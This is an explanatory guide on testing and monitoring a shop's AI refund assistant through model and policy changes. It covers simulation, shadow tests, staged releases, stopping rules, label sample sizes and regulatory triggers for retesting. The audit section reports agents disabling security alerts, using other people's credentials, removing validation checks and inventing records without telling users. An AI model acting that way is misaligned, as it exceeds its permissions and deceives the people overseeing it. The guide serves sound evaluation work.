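Deployment simulation is well suited to the shop's model replacement. The customers and rules are supposed to stay the same, so last month's conversations are a reasonable guide to next month's. For the shop's other changes, the method leaves out what the shop needs to test.

If all the past customers wrote in English, there are no Spanish conversations to replay. The refund window causes a less obvious problem. Each replay keeps the conversation up to the chosen message, including the old assistant's replies, so the old assistant may already have told the customer that the limit was 30 days. That limit no longer applies, but if the new assistant declined the request, it would contradict an earlier promise. Customers may also ask sooner once they know they have only 14 days, which would change how many requests arrive from day 15 to day 30.

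The shop could edit the old conversations by replacing the policy page, removing outdated promises and changing purchase dates. This would give it realistic wording for its matched pairs. However, the edited conversations would no longer be a random sample of what customers send, so the shop could not use the failure rate on them to forecast next month's.

New abilities cause a similar problem. Conversations about large refunds used to end with the assistant passing the customer to staff, so they contain no examples of what customers say to an assistant that can pay them £400 on the spot, or of what the assistant does when they argue. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

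Their method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't fully capture how users and the model adjust to each other over a conversation. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those experiments concerned ChatGPT's existing uses. The study also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so a shop that asks customers for photographs of faulty kettles would have to find a way to include those photographs.

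Recent conversations are probably the best to sample. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods. Even recent conversations can't represent future customers. A shadow test, in which the new version answers live requests but customers see only the old version's replies, at least reflects current users.

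Simulations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but that would not help if the failure depends on an ability that never appears in the old conversations.

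### Fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits

OpenAI's December 2026 account describes three ways of measuring alignment, each used to answer a different question. The last column gives an equivalent of each for the shop.

| Approach | What it can show | Main limits | For the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known problem is better or worse than in earlier versions | They cover known problems, and the model may act differently in use | Matched pairs and the regression set |
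| Monitoring training and real use | Which problems arise in actual work | Monitors miss some failures, and changes in users and tasks make versions hard to compare | Graded samples of live decisions |
| Adversarial audits | Whether a serious failure can happen under some conditions | They don't show how often it happens in ordinary use | Staff trying to obtain refunds they aren't owed |

Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI found an agent that had disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. But safeguards can hide what a system would do without them, so the shop needs to record the refunds its tool blocks as well as those it pays.

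In an adversarial audit, OpenAI gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour. They can change the task and adjust each attempt based on how the model responded to the last. In these audits, models used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. An audit that needs 10,000 attempts to produce one failure shows that the failure is possible, but those attempts are not a sample of normal use.

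OpenAI checks the failures that audits discover and turns them into fixed tests, which it can run on later models. Deployment simulation shares features with both fixed tests and monitoring, since every model answers the same set of real conversations. OpenAI combines these kinds of evidence when it decides whether to release a model, but its account gives no rule for what to do when they disagree. Which evidence the shop should rely on depends on what it is deciding. If the matched pairs show no errors but 10% of a fair sample of live decisions are wrong, the live sample is the better guide to what customers are getting, and the shop should examine its test to find out why the results differ. If an audit finds a way to obtain unlimited refunds, the shop should fix it even if no customer has tried it.

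So far, most evidence about how well OpenAI's tests predict behaviour in use comes from OpenAI itself. On 13 November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at the company and assess its alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says these evaluations are meant to capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored).

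## Release in stages and decide when to test again

Some things about the assistant can be learned only when customers use it, such as whether they understand a refusal, whether they come back to argue the next day, and whether word spreads that it accepts a certain excuse. The shop can limit the harm from learning these things if it releases the assistant to a few customers at a time and decides beforehand what result would make it stop.

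### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, both versions process the same live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. Chou and colleagues point out that this allows paired comparisons of the two versions' quality, safety and computing cost. A shadow test is close to ideal for the model replacement because live requests are current and messy.

Before the 14-day rule takes effect, the shop can also give the shadow version the new policy page while customers still get 30 days, and have a program work out what each decision should be under the new rule. Spanish-speaking customers don't use the old assistant, but the shadow version can draft answers to the Spanish emails that staff now handle by hand.

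Customers don't see the shadow replies, so the test can't show whether they would understand them, argue with them or give up. Later turns are also hard to interpret. If the old version asks for an order number and the new one would have asked for a photograph, the customer's next message answers a question the new version never asked. The shop also has to disconnect the shadow version's refund tool to avoid paying refunds twice, so the test can't reveal a refund that the assistant announces but fails to issue.

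### A small release and a comparison group

To see how customers react, the shop has to let some of them use the new version. Engineers call this limited first release a canary release. Lonkar would make an update permanent only after it meets criteria set before the canary begins. Besides limiting the share of customers, the shop can restrict which tools the system may use, how many actions it may take and how much it may spend. For example, the shop might cap refunds at $50 at first.

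Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week.

| Share of customers | Length | Requests | What the stage can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | 50 | Gross faults. At a 10% failure rate, at least one failure is almost certain (99.5%), but at 1% the chance is only 39% |
| 20% | 2 weeks | 400 | Whether the failure rate is nearer 1% or 3% |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 2,000 | Differences from the old version in complaints, abandoned conversations and repeat contacts |

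In the last stage, the other half of the customers stay with the old version as a comparison group. Without one, the shop might blame the new model for a rise in complaints that happens every January. It should assign versions at random, by customer instead of by request, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a dispute. Staff would have to label about 770 conversations in each group to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

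Both groups need the same refund rule, as in the regression test. Spanish-speaking customers have no old version, so the email service can again serve as the comparison.

Even 400 requests include only about 24 from day 15 to day 30, and seven weeks may be too short for customers to learn which excuses work. Chou and colleagues suggest measuring cumulative effects with longer-term holdbacks, in which a small random group keeps the old version for months. The shop could do this only while the provider still offers the old model.

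### Stopping rules

Lonkar also calls for an explicit stop condition and a person explicitly authorised to act on it. The new version must stay unchanged throughout the canary release.

People watching a release tend to look at the results every day, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate when checked once has a rate of about 19% when checked ten times as the results accumulate. Lonkar therefore requires either statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed operational limits.

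A simple count is a fixed limit of this kind. The shop could decide to stop at the tenth wrong decision in the first 400 requests. Because a count never goes down, checking it every hour doesn't change the odds of reaching the limit. A version that gets 1% of requests wrong would reach the limit 0.8% of the time, and one that gets 3% wrong would reach it 76% of the time. One that gets 10% wrong would reach it after about 100 requests. For some failures the limit should be one. If the assistant announces a refund and never issues it, the shop should stop and find out why.

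Restoring the old version won't recover money already paid to customers, and if the assistant keeps notes, the shop may also need to restore those from a saved copy. Lonkar recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance, which seems right, since a shop that first tries it during an incident may discover that the old prompt no longer works with the refund tool.

### What monitoring can detect

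After the full release, changes in the inputs are easy to detect without judging any replies. A program can measure how many messages are in Spanish, how many days have passed since each purchase and how long the conversations are.

A change in the right answer is much harder to notice, because detecting it requires newly labelled outcomes. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the correct labels for a deployed system may arrive late or never. A customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses might complain three weeks later, or shop elsewhere without complaining.

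Someone has to label a sample of refund decisions by checking the shop's current rule, even though a program can calculate most of them from the purchase date. That program can be out of date, as can the required decisions in the test cases. If management cuts the refund window to 7 days and nobody updates the policy page or the program, the failure rate on the manager's screen will stay at 1%.

### How many conversations to label

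Suppose the assistant normally gets 1% of decisions wrong, and the shop wants to notice if the rate rises to 3%. Each week, staff label a random sample of decisions as right or wrong and raise an alarm if the number of wrong ones reaches a limit.

| Labelled each week | Alarm at | False-alarm rate per week | False alarms to expect | Chance of noticing a 3% rate in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
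| 100 | 4 wrong | 1.8% | About one a year | 35% |
| 260 | 6 wrong | 4.8% | Two or three a year | 79% |
| 415 | 10 wrong | 1.0% | One every two years | 80% |

With 415 labels a week, the shop gets a 1% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If the problem persists, the chance of missing it two weeks in a row is 4%. At two minutes per label, this takes about 14 hours a week. The 260-label plan takes less time and is nearly as sensitive, but it raises a false alarm every few months, so staff may start to ignore the alarms.

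The overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the assistant's error rate on requests from day 15 to day 30 rose from 1% to 15%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.8%, and staff using the 415-label plan would notice in about one week in four. Only about 60 such requests arrive each week, so staff can label all of them. At a 15% error rate, they would find about nine wrong decisions a week instead of the usual one or none.

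Commey suggests running the same checks before release and in production, and investigating when the results differ. The shop would then grade live conversations by the same rules it uses for the regression set.

### Why evidence ages

A test result can become less useful even if nobody touches the system, because customers, rules and the provider's model may change. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe this as a decline in confidence. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence that a decision D is warranted given the evidence E, and τ(D) for the minimum that the decision requires. An evaluability gap exists when Conf(D | E) < τ(D). Without new evidence, they suggest, confidence falls roughly as

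Conf(D | E(t)) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, t₀, and λ is the rate of decay. The time until the next test is then ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ. If the shop starts at 0.95, requires 0.80 and loses about 2% of its confidence a week, it should retest after about nine weeks. At 0.5% a week, it could wait about 34.

These rates are invented, and Srivastava and Sah don't measure any. They present the curve as an illustration, not a derived result. In a footnote they acknowledge that real decay often happens in jumps, such as when a regulation changes or a competing system appears, and that confidence doesn't always move steadily downwards. They think a more faithful model would let λ vary at random and respond to signals from the environment.

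The shop's evidence about the refund window fits the footnote better than the curve. The evidence stays equally good for as long as the 14-day rule is in force. As soon as the rule changes, it no longer shows how the assistant will handle requests whose right answer has changed.

The smooth curve still makes sense for changes that the shop can't see. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week of an unannounced change that makes the evidence worthless. The chance that none has happened after t weeks is 0.98^t, which is almost exactly e^(−0.02t). Someone who can observe the change doesn't need the curve, because their confidence should stay the same until the change happens and then drop.

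### Fixed dates or named conditions

Srivastava and Sah argue that retesting should be scheduled by the measured rate of decay instead of the calendar. That would make sense if the shop knew the rate, but a business can't estimate it from a year of records with only one or two relevant changes.

The shop is better off retesting whenever a visible change it has listed in advance occurs, such as a new refund window, an edited prompt or a new kind of customer, even if the last test was a week ago. It should also test on fixed dates to catch changes it can't see, such as a provider updating a model under the same name without notice. If a hidden change is equally likely at any time, tests every 13 weeks will find it after six or seven weeks on average, assuming the tests cover it. Running the regression set every week would cut the average to half a week for any change the set can detect.

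A condition for retesting works only if someone is responsible for noticing when it is met. If the marketing team sets the refund window and the engineers run the tests, the engineers may not learn that the window has changed until a customer tells them.

### What the rules require after a change

Medical devices have the most developed rules for planned changes. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally submit a device for review again if a change affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan describes the changes, sets out the tests and acceptance criteria for them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer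 can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. It will probably need a new submission if it departs from the plan or makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover.

The FDA's August 2025 edition is now the final version of the guidance, and its summary describes the same three parts. It calls for evidence that the device will continue to be safe and effective. A plan to retrain a device for a new group of patients could include a test of whether it had adjusted to them, but the general approach doesn't require a discriminating test. Few companies seem to use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research covering 2023 to 2025, in which most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices did not have one.

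Generative AI fits this approach less well, because the manufacturer can't list every input in advance. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper recognises that a device can change through its prompts, retrieval or guardrails as well as its model, and the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes this monitoring as repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review sampled outputs, and detecting drift. The clinicians' review matters most when the correct answer has changed, because an old benchmark would still score outputs against the old answer. The discussion paper is not guidance,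 and RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that US and British regulators were still working on their frameworks in October 2026.

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk.

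The EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign it agree to update their report on a model if they have reason to think their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and findings that cast doubt on whether its evaluations apply outside the test. For a developer's most capable models, the code also generally requires an update at least every six months.

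AI companies also set their own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if those changes mean earlier reports no longer apply. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on one should check its date.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Evidence required |
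|---|---|---|
| US change control plans | A significant change outside the approved plan, or one that departs from it | Continued safety and effectiveness |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Continued compliance |
| EU code of practice | Doubt about the existing justification, or the passing of six months | Risks still acceptable |
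| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or a deployment change that makes old reports inapplicable | Dangerous capabilities measured, and safeguards sufficient for them |

None of these rules specifically requires evidence that a system has adapted. The EU code comes closest, because it requires developers to consider whether old evaluations still apply. A company could satisfy the others with good new scores, without showing that its tests can distinguish an adapted system from an unadapted one. For most regulators this is reasonable, since patients and customers need the right result, whatever produced it. But a shop that wants to know whether its assistant will follow the next rule change has to require that evidence itself.

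### The refund assistant's decision record

The shop's manager can put the whole decision on one page. The results below are invented, and the pass marks were set before the tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | New model (dated version), edited prompt, 14-day policy page, same refund tool. Staff still review large refunds |
| Period covered | 13 weeks from full release |
| Refund window: claim | For purchases made after the change, the assistant follows the window on the policy page |
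| Refund window: evidence | 40 of 40 pairs correct when only the purchase age differed, and 38 of 40 when only the page differed (pass mark 36 for each). The unadapted comparison system got none of the purchase-age pairs |
| New model: claim | Accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the old model's |
| New model: evidence | On 1,000 cases run on both versions, 12 repairs and 8 new failures, a gain of 0.4 points (95% interval −0.5 to +1.3). Staff read all 20 and found no serious new failure |
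| Spanish-speaking customers: claim | The assistant gets no more than 5% of their requests wrong |
| Spanish-speaking customers: evidence | 8 wrong decisions in 400 live requests during the staged release, or 2% (95% interval 0.9% to 3.9%) |
| Test compared with use | The same 40 requests, sent through the website and the test copy, led to the same decision 39 times |
| Still untested | Changes to other parts of the policy. Languages other than English and Spanish. Large refunds without staff review. Purchases from before the change, which staff handle. Only 24 of the Spanish requests came from day 15 to day 30, and with no errors among them the failure rate could still be 12% |
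| Wording the evidence permits | "The assistant applies the 14-day window and followed the policy page in nearly all tests where we changed it. Any loss of accuracy from the new model is probably under one point. It got 2% of its first 400 Spanish requests wrong." |
| Wording to avoid | "The assistant has adapted to Spanish-speaking customers." The decisions were mostly right, but nothing shows that the assistant adjusted |
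| Retest at once if | The refund policy, model, prompt or refund tool changes. Staff stop reviewing large refunds. More than 2% of requests arrive in an untested language. Requests from day 15 to day 30 exceed 10% of the total. The weekly sample of 415 contains 10 wrong decisions |
| Retest anyway | Regression set every week, full set of tests after 13 weeks |
| Authority to stop | Refunds manager, without further approval |
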